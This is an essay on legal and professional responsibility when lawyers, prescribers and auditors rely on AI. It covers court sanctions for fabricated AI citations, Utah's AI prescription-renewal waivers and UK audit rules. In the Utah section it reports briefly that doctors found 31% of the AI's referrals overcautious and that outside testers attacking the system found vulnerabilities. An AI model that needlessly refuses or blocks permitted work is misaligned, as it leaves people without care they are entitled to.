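Joe and Kula relied on their firm's ban on AI. Robinson gave it little weight, because a ban without training, enforcement or checking does nothing about a brief from co-counsel outside the firm. She was just as unimpressed by Seth's promise never to use AI to find case law again. In her view, he had broken the rule by using a tool he did not understand and failing to check its output, and the promise addressed neither fault.

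### Different penalties on appeal

Rule 11 does not apply to appeals. Federal appeals courts instead use a rule of appellate procedure that lets them discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and their inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process. Both give judges wide discretion, which judges used very differently in 2026.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated* (Chief Judge Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit ordered Heather Hersh to pay $2,500 over a reply brief with sixteen fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The appeal challenged Rule 11 sanctions against Hersh's colleague and their firm, and the court had already overturned those sanctions. When the court asked Hersh to explain the quotations, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". She did not admit using AI until the judges asked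 her directly. The judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *United States v. Farris*, where it took away a court-appointed defence lawyer's fees, removed the lawyer from the case and referred the lawyer for possible discipline (Bobb, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*). In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the same court fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to UIC Law Library. The Seventh Circuit only admonished the lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal.

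Bobb attributes the contrast between *Farris* and *Dec* mainly to the harm done. The errors in *Farris* delayed, at public expense, the criminal appeal of a defendant who could not afford a lawyer. The few bad citations in *Dec* were in a section on the standard of review and did not affect the merits. The lawyer in *Dec* had also accepted responsibility. In *Whiting*, the judges stressed that they had to verify every citation individually.

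Harm and candour explain much of the pattern of sanctions, but not the amounts. Hersh misled the court, and a magistrate judge had warned her about her conduct in an earlier case, yet she paid a sixth of what the court in *Whiting* imposed on each lawyer. A lawyer who files a false citation can't predict the size of the sanction with much confidence. The range now also includes suspension, which the Ninth Circuit imposed on two immigration lawyers in June in *LNU v. Blanche*, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

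### England: referral, contempt and the heads of firms

English courts address similar conduct through a lawyer's professional duties to the court. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered two cases together. In one, the barrister Sarah Forey had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a council. In the other, the solicitor Abid Hussain had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 authorities cited in that case, 18 did not exist.

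Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if they relied on a trainee's work. A court can respond to a breach with a public admonition, a costs order, striking out, referral to the lawyer's regulator, contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Sharp thought an admonition alone would rarely be enough.

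Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. Hussain's conduct did not meet that test, but Forey's met the threshold for starting proceedings because the court rejected her account of where the cases came from. The court chose not to start them, partly because she was very junior and there were unanswered questions about her supervision. It referred her to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and the solicitors in both cases to the SRA.

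In the judgment, Sharp also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures to make their lawyers comply, and warned that courts in future cases would ask whether they had.

American ethics guidance places a similar duty on managers and supervisors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas quoted a 2024 American Bar Association opinion that requires managing lawyers to establish clear policies on generative AI and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff comply. Under Texas guidance, which the court also cited, lawyers should always verify AI responses and should not bill clients for the time AI saves. State disciplinary authorities handle breaches of these ethical duties, and Robinson left it to them to decide whether Seth had committed one.

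### Sanctions for people who never used AI

Three of the four lawyers fined in Kansas had no part in using ChatGPT, and they paid $7,000 of the $12,000 in fines. Litigation teams divide their work, and the 1983 committee notes list dependence on "another member of the bar" among the factors that affect what inquiry is reasonable. On that view, Kula, who was working on a different motion, had little reason to recheck an experienced colleague's research.

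Robinson replied that reliance cannot replace inquiry altogether, and that lawyers who do not want to vouch for a brief need not sign it. The second point is a good answer to Joe and Kula, since Rule 11 requires only one signature. It is a weaker answer to Cooper, because a local rule required a Kansas lawyer to sign whatever the Texans wrote. But that rule also required him to participate meaningfully, and the court expects a local lawyer's name to give a filing some credibility.

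Senior Judge Stephen Glickman of the District of Columbia's highest local court has proposed a narrower duty. According to ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.'s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations*, the court decided *Douglas v. Deutsche Bank* in September 2026, after a lawyer used Google's AI search tool to find cases for her first appeal brief. The court said in its order that every attorney at the firm who signed bore some responsibility. Glickman agreed, but did not think this required each of them to check every citation. He would hold associates responsible for the sections they draft, the principal drafter for the citations overall, and supervisors for any neglect of training.

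Glickman's approach seems more sensible for a large case, because a client gains little from paying five lawyers to look up the same authority. But it works only if the firm knows who did the checking, and nobody on the Lexos team could have shown that. Glickman also wrote only for himself, about appeals that Rule 11 does not cover.

Some judges have also faulted opposing lawyers for missing the fabrications. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from September 2025. The court fined the offending lawyer $10,000 but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not alerted it to the fabrications. A Minnesota trial judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the cases his opponent cited. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes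 a New York appellate judge who told opposing counsel that anyone "reading the briefs and responding to the briefs" would have noticed something wrong.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, objects that many citations support uncontroversial points, and that clients pay for the time lawyers spend finding them, confirming that an error is more than a typo and writing it up. Courts reply that lawyers must already do a basic check of the cases to answer each other's arguments, and that judges should not be the last line of defence.

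So far, courts have relied on this reply to criticize lawyers or deny them fees more often than to fine them. Rule 11 offers little support for it, because a lawyer certifies only the papers she presents herself. The harshest result came in a California dispute over custody of a dog. The lawyer had copied fake cases cited by her opponent into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. When her client appealed because the order relied on fake cases, the appeals court held that he had forfeited the point. Because that lawyer had put the citations before the court herself, the decision only weakly supports punishing someone who merely failed to spot them.

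### What the client loses

The client usually has no part in the error but may still lose an argument because of it. Robinson struck Lexos's brief on the expert and allowed a replacement without the false material. Only three case citations remained, none specific to the dispute, and she refused to let Lexos add better ones. Lexos therefore had to defend its expert with almost no authority, although its lawyers might have found some real cases in the time they had.

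In *Douglas*, the law firm asked to keep its brief with the fake citations blacked out. The judges refused, calling this "effectively no sanction at all", and struck the whole brief. National Mortgage Professional's *AI Errors Leave Mortgage Trustee Without Brief In Foreclosure Appeal* (2026) notes that the order neither accused Deutsche Bank of misconduct nor overturned the foreclosure judgment it was defending. The bank was lucky to be defending a judgment, because a party that has already won can still win an appeal without a brief, while a party bringing one needs to persuade the court that the judge below was wrong.

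Glickman regretted that striking the brief "penalizes the innocent client for its counsel's offense". He thought the court had few alternatives, because it could use its inherent power to fine a lawyer only for bad faith, and the record showed only negligence, or perhaps gross negligence. A court with a power like Rule 11 can put more of the punishment on the lawyer.

Some clients lose the whole case. UIC Law Library reports that in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims after repeated breaches of its rules, including briefs with apparently hallucinated authorities. Rule 11 bars courts from fining clients for bad legal arguments, but the committee's notes expressly preserve dismissal. The client can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but has to show that the lost claim was worth something.

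### When software checks the brief or files it

Some lawyers now use one AI system to check another. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* reproduces an April 2026 ruling against a Pennsylvania lawyer named Rajan. He had checked his citations with an AI-assisted research tool, but at least one was still made up. Rajan argued that the court's standing order on AI did not clearly require "human verification only". Judge Kai Scott fined him $5,000, twice the penalty for his earlier breach.

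Citation checkers also miss errors that don't involve fake cases. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (August 2026), a patent lawyer filed an AI-drafted brief that proposed the wrong meaning for his own client's patent terms. He had edited the draft section by section but overlooked one page, and his opponents spent time answering an argument his client had never meant to make. Judge Choe-Groves imposed no sanction because the lawyer had disclosed the mistake quickly and taken full responsibility, but she warned that another AI error in the case might lead to sanctions.

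In each of these cases a person decided to file the document. An AI agent, meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself, could make that decision instead if a lawyer gave it access to her court account. Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an electronic filing counts as a lawyer's signature if it is made through her account with her authorisation and has her name in the signature block. If she authorised the agent to file a brief she had not read, she would be in much the same position as Joe and Kula. If she had not authorised the filing, the brief would arguably be unsigned, and the court would have to strike it unless she promptly corrected the problem.

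A standing instruction to file routine motions whenever a deadline approaches is harder to classify. The lawyer could argue that she made a reasonable inquiry when she tested the system and approved its templates. Under Scalia's account of the signature, this argument would probably fail, because she would not have applied her own judgment to the particular paper. Her argument would be strongest for a motion so standard that it required no further judgment, such as an unopposed request for more time.

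People who represent themselves make the same certification when they sign, so they would also be responsible for an agent's filing. Elrod noted in *Fletcher* that a federal court in Mississippi had ordered a self-represented litigant to pay the costs that fabricated citations caused. Rule 11 permits sanctions only against attorneys, law firms and parties, so a judge normally could not use it to sanction the company that built the agent.

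## Prescribing under a licensing waiver

Under a contract that state officials signed in October 2025, Utah lets software from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions for drugs such as blood pressure tablets and antidepressants. The state's licensing division will not pursue the company for practising without a licence, but federal rules on prescribing still apply. No court has offered a comparable waiver of Rule 11 to a lawyer whose software files briefs she has not read.

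### Who may prescribe

Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, ordinary prescription drugs, like opioids, require a prescription from a licensed practitioner. Congress left the licensing to the states, whose rules differ and change. In recent years Utah has let nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants prescribe, to reduce its doctors' workload. A state can also license someone to prescribe only certain drugs. Missouri's Department of Health and Senior Services stated in a settlement that one practitioner could prescribe drugs in Schedule II, the most restricted group with an accepted medical use, only if the drugs contained the opioid hydrocodone.

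Renewing a prescription is part of the reserved act. The federal Act lets a pharmacist refill a drug only if the prescriber authorised it, either in the original prescription or later. When those refills run out, the patient normally has to go back to a practitioner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the state's exception for emergencies. A pharmacist may supply 30 days of a non-controlled drug, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber, if the patient is currently taking it and the pharmacy has it on file. Utah therefore already allowed a month's supply without the prescriber's approval, but it came from a pharmacist, who could lose their licence.

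### The Doctronic agreement, clause by clause

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it power to make regulatory mitigation agreements. The Office's director, Zach Boyd, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that companies can apply when the law is ambiguous about their product or forbids it. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the Office had already made agreements with ElizaChat, which has a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and with Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

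The last signature on the Doctronic contract is dated 24 October 2025, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's published text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Deseret News (2026) reported that the programme went live in December. The state announced it on 6 January.

Clause A of the waiver lets Doctronic's AI renew a verified prescription for anyone who lives in Utah and send its approval to a Utah-licensed pharmacist. In clause B, the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces Utah's licensing laws, agrees not to enforce them against "unlawful conduct", chiefly practising without a licence. This covers only these renewals, and only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Clause C likewise waives enforcement of the state's telehealth rules, provided the AI meets most of a human provider's duties.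 The duties from which it is exempt include keeping medical records and making them available to each patient.

Clause D protects a human. A doctor or nurse who works for Doctronic may appear as the "named prescriber" on a renewal that the AI decided. The Division will not discipline her for unlawful or unprofessional conduct if she did nothing except lend her name, and had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. (For the physicians' conduct statute the drafters typed the wrong title number, which sends a literal reader to Utah's tax code, but the link underneath goes to the right place.)

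In Kansas, Judge Robinson fined Joe and Kula for lending their names to briefs they had not read. Utah's clause D protects a prescriber who does much the same, but not one who also telephones a patient about a dizzy spell or answers a pharmacist's question. The drafters presumably wanted ordinary standards to apply to anyone who actually treats the patient, but the clause also gives a cautious doctor a reason to avoid such contact. It probably does not protect a doctor who checks the AI's work carelessly, since checking a renewal is more than lending her name.

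No clause contains a promise to the pharmacist who fills the order. Most pharmacists do not work for Doctronic, so clause D does not cover them, and they have to rely on the permission in clause A.

In return, Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. It must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. Its monthly reports to the Office must include how often doctors agreed with the software. If Doctronic breaches these duties and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the breach, the agreement becomes void and the Division may take action in the usual way. The Office can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Doctronic must have the "financial resources" to run the system responsibly, but the agreement sets no minimum sum and does not require insurance.

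Doctronic must also indemnify the Office and the Division against claims over the pilot, including lawsuits by patients. Under two clauses, the agreement does not take away any legal remedy from anyone the AI harms.

| Consequence | After the waiver |
|---|---|
| Compensation | Remains. Patients can still sue Doctronic and anyone else who was at fault |
| Professional discipline | The Division gives it up for permitted renewals, both for the company and for a clinician who only lends her name. It can still act against other misconduct |
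| Criminal punishment | Largely remains. Practising medicine without a licence is a third-degree felony in Utah, and only the Division, not prosecutors, promised to hold back |
| Invalidity | Utah accepts the AI's authorisation. The federal requirement of a licensed practitioner is unchanged |

### A renewal from request to pharmacy

Suppose a rancher in Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has run out of refills. Under Schedule B, the company's safety plan, she opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside verification company and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The software checks that the name on the label matches hers and reads the dose. It searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for more recent records. If her doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah.

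If the records match, the AI asks her why she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. When her answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked for the pharmacist as coming from an AI system. It cannot raise her dose or start her on a new drug. It must refer complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and both she and the pharmacist can ask for one. The company charges $4 for a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

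The AI may renew only the drugs on an attached formulary, which originally listed 192, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban. The formulary includes no controlled drugs, so the AI cannot renew the surgeon's oxycodone. The Office wrote in its memorandum that the list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with its proposal, in the same memorandum, to require current laboratory results before the AI renews apixaban and some others.

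Schedule B divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

Becker's Hospital Review reported a different first threshold, 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The formulary has nine classes, so that version would require doctors to check 2,250 prescriptions before their role was reduced. Schedule B sets the threshold at 250 patients across the whole system. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, gives the same figure. Reaching the threshold does not automatically start the second phase, because the state has said that Doctronic must first show consistent safety.

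In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. In that phase, a licensed doctor approves each renewal before it takes effect, which is close to ordinary adoption of a draft. The waiver matters most from phase two, when the AI's decision would go to the pharmacy before any review. Fierce Healthcare says that 10% of decisions would be reviewed in phase two, whereas Schedule B requires a check of every decision. The Office can amend Schedule B in writing, but unless it has done so, every decision must still be checked.

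Time may be a bigger obstacle, because the agreement runs for twelve months from signature, not from launch, and its first term ended in October 2026. The Office may grant one extension of up to a year. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among four AI pilots in the state.

### What the first results measured

Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of cases. The figure comes from a study, co-written by the company's two founders, that compared how the AI and board-certified clinicians would treat new complaints in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. They agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81% of those visits. The study did not test whether the AI could decide if a patient should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days, which is a different task.

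The state has since published figures for actual renewals in the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9% (six or seven of every hundred requests), they wanted more information first, such as laboratory results. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. The Office welcomed the caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

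A second doctor looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This figure overstates the system's performance, because adding a second opinion could only raise it. The State of Utah makes a fairer comparison in its slides, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, so the independent review the state has begun should provide stronger evidence.

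About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities. The Office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

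### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They called overseeing refills a task "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", because each refill is a chance to adjust a dose, catch a side effect or notice that a drug no longer works. They warned that a patient who keeps renewing without that assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

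The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two officials in charge replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, and complained in a footnote that it should have agreed on its letter at a public meeting. The board had few other options, because the Division had already promised not to impose discipline, the usual response to practice without a licence.

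The state's reply was a strong answer to the call for immediate suspension, because in phase one a patient gets at least as much of a doctor's attention as in many ordinary clinics. It was weaker on the later phases, which were the board's main concern. The American College of Physicians shared this concern, writing in its own letter that agreement rates do not by themselves show that the tool is safe to work alone. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argued that renewal takes individual judgment and is not a low-risk clerical job.

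The Office's memorandum of 6 May addressed how much information the AI can have about a patient. A pharmacy record shows which drugs she collected, but not her kidney tests or a specialist's note telling her to stop taking one. The Office pointed out that human prescribers often have no more information than this. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. The Office also admitted that a full record matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

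The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that it note the patients' reasons if they decline both. Requiring one or the other would have closed the gap, but 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the Office feared that a requirement would exclude the people the pilot was meant to help.

The board did win some changes. The Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs, and adding screening questions and doctor's visits for blood thinners and steroids. According to the state's slides, one drug has been removed from the formulary and Doctronic faces tighter requirements on records. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the Office and the board now have a joint working group.

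### The right to sue, and the terms of service

Under the agreement, the state's waiver does not take away patients' legal remedies, but the agreement did not stop Doctronic from asking patients to give them up. The Office found that its terms of service stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and disclaimed any doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages for each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would exceed $200 only for a patient with more than fifty renewals in six months.

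A court might well have refused to enforce such terms against a patient seriously injured by a renewal, but she would have had to sue to find out. The Office thought that a company whose AI exercises clinical judgment should face the same malpractice liability as a clinician. It proposed deleting the malpractice waiver, removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and exempting renewals from the cap. The state's slides list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

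Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind, and Becker's Hospital Review reported that the policy holds the system to a physician's standard. Such insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins a claim will be paid, but it does not make the company liable, since a liability insurer generally pays only when its customer legally owes the money. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said courts have not worked out whether the company carries the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. It is also unclear how a court might divide damages among the company, doctor and pharmacist.

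### The federal rule Utah could not waive

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic's agreement leaves the company subject to every federal law and responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

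In phase one Doctronic has a good answer, because a licensed doctor authorises each renewal. In the later phases it would have to argue either that Utah's permission makes the AI a practitioner "licensed by law", or that the named prescriber is the one prescribing. The first argument looks weak, because Utah has issued only a permission and a promise not to enforce, not a licence, and its code forbids state agencies to treat AI as a person. The second depends on how much the named prescriber has to do. If she never saw the renewal, she resembles the Australian tax officer in *Pintarich*, whose letter, which the officer had not read, contained no decision.

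Supporters can fairly reply that Congress left states to decide who may prescribe, and that Utah has decided. No court has ruled on this argument yet. Until one does, pharmacists bear part of the risk, because dispensing without a valid prescription is a federal misdemeanour that requires no proof of intent. The FDA's present attitude offers them some reassurance, but prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, and a later administration may disagree.

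The FDA also regulates some medical software as a device. Congress exempted certain programs that only make recommendations to health professionals, if those professionals can check the reasons for themselves. A program that sends prescription renewals to pharmacies on its own would be hard to fit within that exemption.

The Healthy Technology Act would settle the prescribing question. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in Congress in January 2025, as he had in earlier sessions. It would let AI qualify as a practitioner under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if the state concerned authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. An agreement like Utah's would satisfy the first condition at most. The more natural reading of present law is that software does not qualify, but the bill's supporters could argue that the law is merely unclear,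 since the bill's official title describes it as a measure to "clarify" that AI can qualify.

### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

Doctronic's AI continues a treatment that a human chose. In Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, the AI can issue a patient's first prescription for acne, so no human has chosen the treatment beforehand. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments.

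*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. These thresholds are lower than Doctronic's, although the task is harder because the AI has to diagnose the patient before choosing a drug. The main reason to accept lower thresholds is the narrow list of drugs, since a wrong acne cream will usually do much less damage than a wrong blood thinner.

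The state applied lessons from its first contract to its agreement with Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts the twelve-month trial when the product reaches customers, so a slow launch no longer uses up the trial. Nolla must submit its user terms to the Office before launch, and they may not limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's authorised outputs, a protection Doctronic's patients did not have at the start.

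The new wording on remedies, however, is narrower. The Doctronic agreement preserves the remedies of anyone the AI harms. Nolla's preserves the remedies that people *physically* harmed by the AI have under laws the agreement does not waive, with an exception for matters "related to the relief granted". A patient with a chemical burn is plainly covered, but one who paid for months of useless cream might have to argue about whether the agreement affects her claim, although nothing in it expressly takes the claim away.

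### Medical AI without a waiver

A company that offers the same service without an agreement has none of these promises. In Utah, the Division could proceed against it for unlawful conduct, and would have to name the company or someone who works there. The Division could also discipline a doctor who had let the company use her name.

A chatbot that tells a user which cream to ask for has not prescribed it, because no pharmacist could dispense it on the chatbot's recommendation. The chatbot may still be practising medicine, which state laws usually define broadly enough to include diagnosis and treatment. Boards applied those definitions with human impostors in mind, and applying them to a general-purpose chatbot requires distinguishing health information from diagnosis.

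Some legislatures have given regulators an easier case to prove. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, lets the health licensing boards act against companies whose AI uses titles or phrases that falsely imply a licensed professional is providing the care. A board only has to prove that the AI used such language, not that its advice amounted to practicing medicine. Illinois went further for psychotherapy in August 2025, barring AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and allowing fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. A company there cannot avoid liability by disclosing that its therapist is an AI.

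## The audit opinion: a firm and a named partner

Illinois had to pass a new law to stop AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own. Britain's existing rules already prevent software from giving an audit opinion, because only an eligible person or firm may audit a company and a named individual must sign a firm's report. AI can still do much of the work behind the opinion, but if that work is poor, both the firm and the partner in charge may be held responsible.

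### What the opinion asserts

A company's directors prepare its annual accounts, and the auditor reports on them to the shareholders. Under Part 16 of the Companies Act 2006, the report must state whether, in the auditor's opinion, the accounts give a "true and fair view" of the company's financial position and its profit or loss. It must also state whether the accounts comply with the accounting framework and the Act. The auditor qualifies the report if they have reservations, and must mention any material uncertainty that casts significant doubt on whether the company can stay in business.

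Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance" that financial statements are free of material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to affect readers' decisions. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but less than certainty, so the opinion is not a guarantee.

Under section 1212 of the Companies Act 2006, an auditor must belong to a recognised supervisory body, such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), and be eligible under its rules. If a company's auditor was ineligible, the government can order a second audit.

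### Who signs

Before the Companies Act 2006, an audit firm's engagement partner did not have to sign the audit report in their own name. The Act's explanatory notes trace the change to a European directive of the same year. Under section 505, published copies of the report must normally give the partner's name, though a company can withhold it if there is a serious risk of violence or intimidation.

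The signature mainly shows regulators and shareholders who was in charge. Under section 504, signing does not by itself expose the partner to extra civil liability.

In the United States, the firm signs the audit report in its own name. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, requires the firm to name the engagement partner separately, on Form AP. The board had considered requiring partners to sign, but it settled on the form in 2015, partly because critics feared that naming partners in the report would expose them to more lawsuits. Investors can find out who ran an audit by looking up the form, and the PCAOB can discipline a partner who did not personally sign the report.

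British law also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly cause an audit report to include something materially misleading, false or deceptive. The penalty under section 507 is a fine. The offence covers a firm's directors, members, employees and agents only if they are themselves eligible to be the company's auditor, so it would not normally apply to an engineer who built a faulty AI tool. ICAEW's *Audit-related provisions* reports the government's view that recklessness is a very high hurdle, because the auditor must have personally known that the risks were unreasonable. A partner who naively trusted an AI tool would probably not be reckless in this sense, but one who used the tool knowing it had failed its tests might be.

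### The regulator's guidance on AI

On 30 March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, published guidance on generative AI and AI agents. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator and stresses that it is not a response to poor work. The guidance explains how firms can meet existing standards when they use AI, and creates no new ones.

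The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories:

- **Deficient output.** The tool gets something wrong, for example by leaving a legal dispute out of its summary of board minutes.
- **Misuse of output.** The tool is right but the auditor misreads the result. An auditor might ask it to find leases in a set of contracts, then treat the answer as a full summary and overlook other obligations.
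- **Non-compliant methodology.** The firm's own procedures give the tool a role that auditing standards do not allow, or overstate how much its output proves.

Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output through system design, central testing before release (which the FRC calls certification), staff training and rules, and human review. They can trade these off, so a tool that performs consistently well in tests may need less review. A firm may accept a higher risk of errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to catch a misstatement.

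The FRC defines a human in the loop as someone who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs at runtime" (while the system is in use). With an agentic system, that person may set the goal and step in only at chosen control points. A trainee who approves one step would meet this definition, so having a human in the loop does not mean that the engagement partner has considered the result.

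### From evidence to opinion

Suppose a firm audits a company that maintains lifts under 4,000 contracts. The team first assesses where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. An AI tool can summarise a year's board minutes and flag a customer's threat to sue. In the FRC's example of such a tool, the auditor still has to read the minutes and decide what they mean for the rest of the audit. The FRC accepts that a better system might in theory make this reading unnecessary, but the imaginary firm in its example thought current models too uncertain.

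The team then gathers evidence about revenue, usually by testing a sample of contracts. In the FRC's second example, AI chooses the sample. A language model extracts passages from each contract that may signal a risk of misstated revenue. Some signals are unambiguous, such as the word "refund" or a term longer than a set limit. Others need interpretation, such as whether two promised services are distinct, and the model evaluates each of these with a separate prompt. Another component combines the signals into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

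People make most of the important choices before the tool processes the lift contracts. Audit and accounting specialists choose the signals, their weights and the threshold, and a central team tests the tool on contracts from different industries. The audit team checks that the company meets the firm's criteria for using it. During the audit, the model refers passages to a human when its confidence in them is too low. The auditor considers whether the selection as a whole fits what the team knows about the company, but the firm does not require anyone to check each contract's score.

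A lift contract with an unusual payment clause might therefore get a low score by mistake and never reach a person, though a traditional sample would also leave most of the 4,000 contracts unread. Referral to a human works as a safeguard only if the model flags the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the guidance warns that these tools' output can sound confident when it is wrong. In its example, the FRC partly allows for this by telling auditors to watch for signs that the unselected contracts are riskier than expected.

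Once the tests are complete, the auditor has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, challenge management's estimates, and decide whether any errors are material. A model can draft a response on each point, but UK standards assign the final judgement to the engagement partner.

### What the firm owes and what the partner owes

ISQM (UK) 1, the standard on quality management, requires the firm to have a system that gives reasonable assurance that its staff conduct audits to professional standards, which is why firms often certify AI tools centrally. The standard places ultimate responsibility for that system on the firm's chief executive or managing partner.

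Under ISA (UK) 220, the engagement partner takes overall responsibility for the quality of the individual audit. The partner may assign procedures to other people but remains responsible. Before dating the report, the partner must review audit documentation, talk to the team, and determine that the evidence supports the opinion. The partner must also be satisfied that the team has suitable resources, including technology.

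The fault begins with the firm if its specialists set the contract tool's threshold too high, but the partner is more obviously to blame for letting the team use the tool on contracts in a language the firm never tested. A partner can hardly retest a language model for every client, and ISA (UK) 220 ordinarily lets audit teams depend on the firm's procedures unless they have reason to think those procedures are ineffective. An audit partner can therefore rely on colleagues more than an American lawyer can when signing a brief.

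### The American position

The main US standard on an auditor's general duties is AS 1000, which the PCAOB adopted in May 2024 and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later approved. It replaced four older standards on matters such as independence, competence and professional scepticism. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), related amendments clarify the engagement partner's duty of care in supervising and reviewing the audit. They also cut the time for completing the audit file from 45 days to 14, which reduces the opportunity to alter the file improperly.

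None of this is a specific rule for AI. Svetlana Gadzhieva, an accountant writing for CalCPA, the California accountants' society, notes that separate amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not specifically cover AI either. Firms largely assume that existing standards permit its use, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

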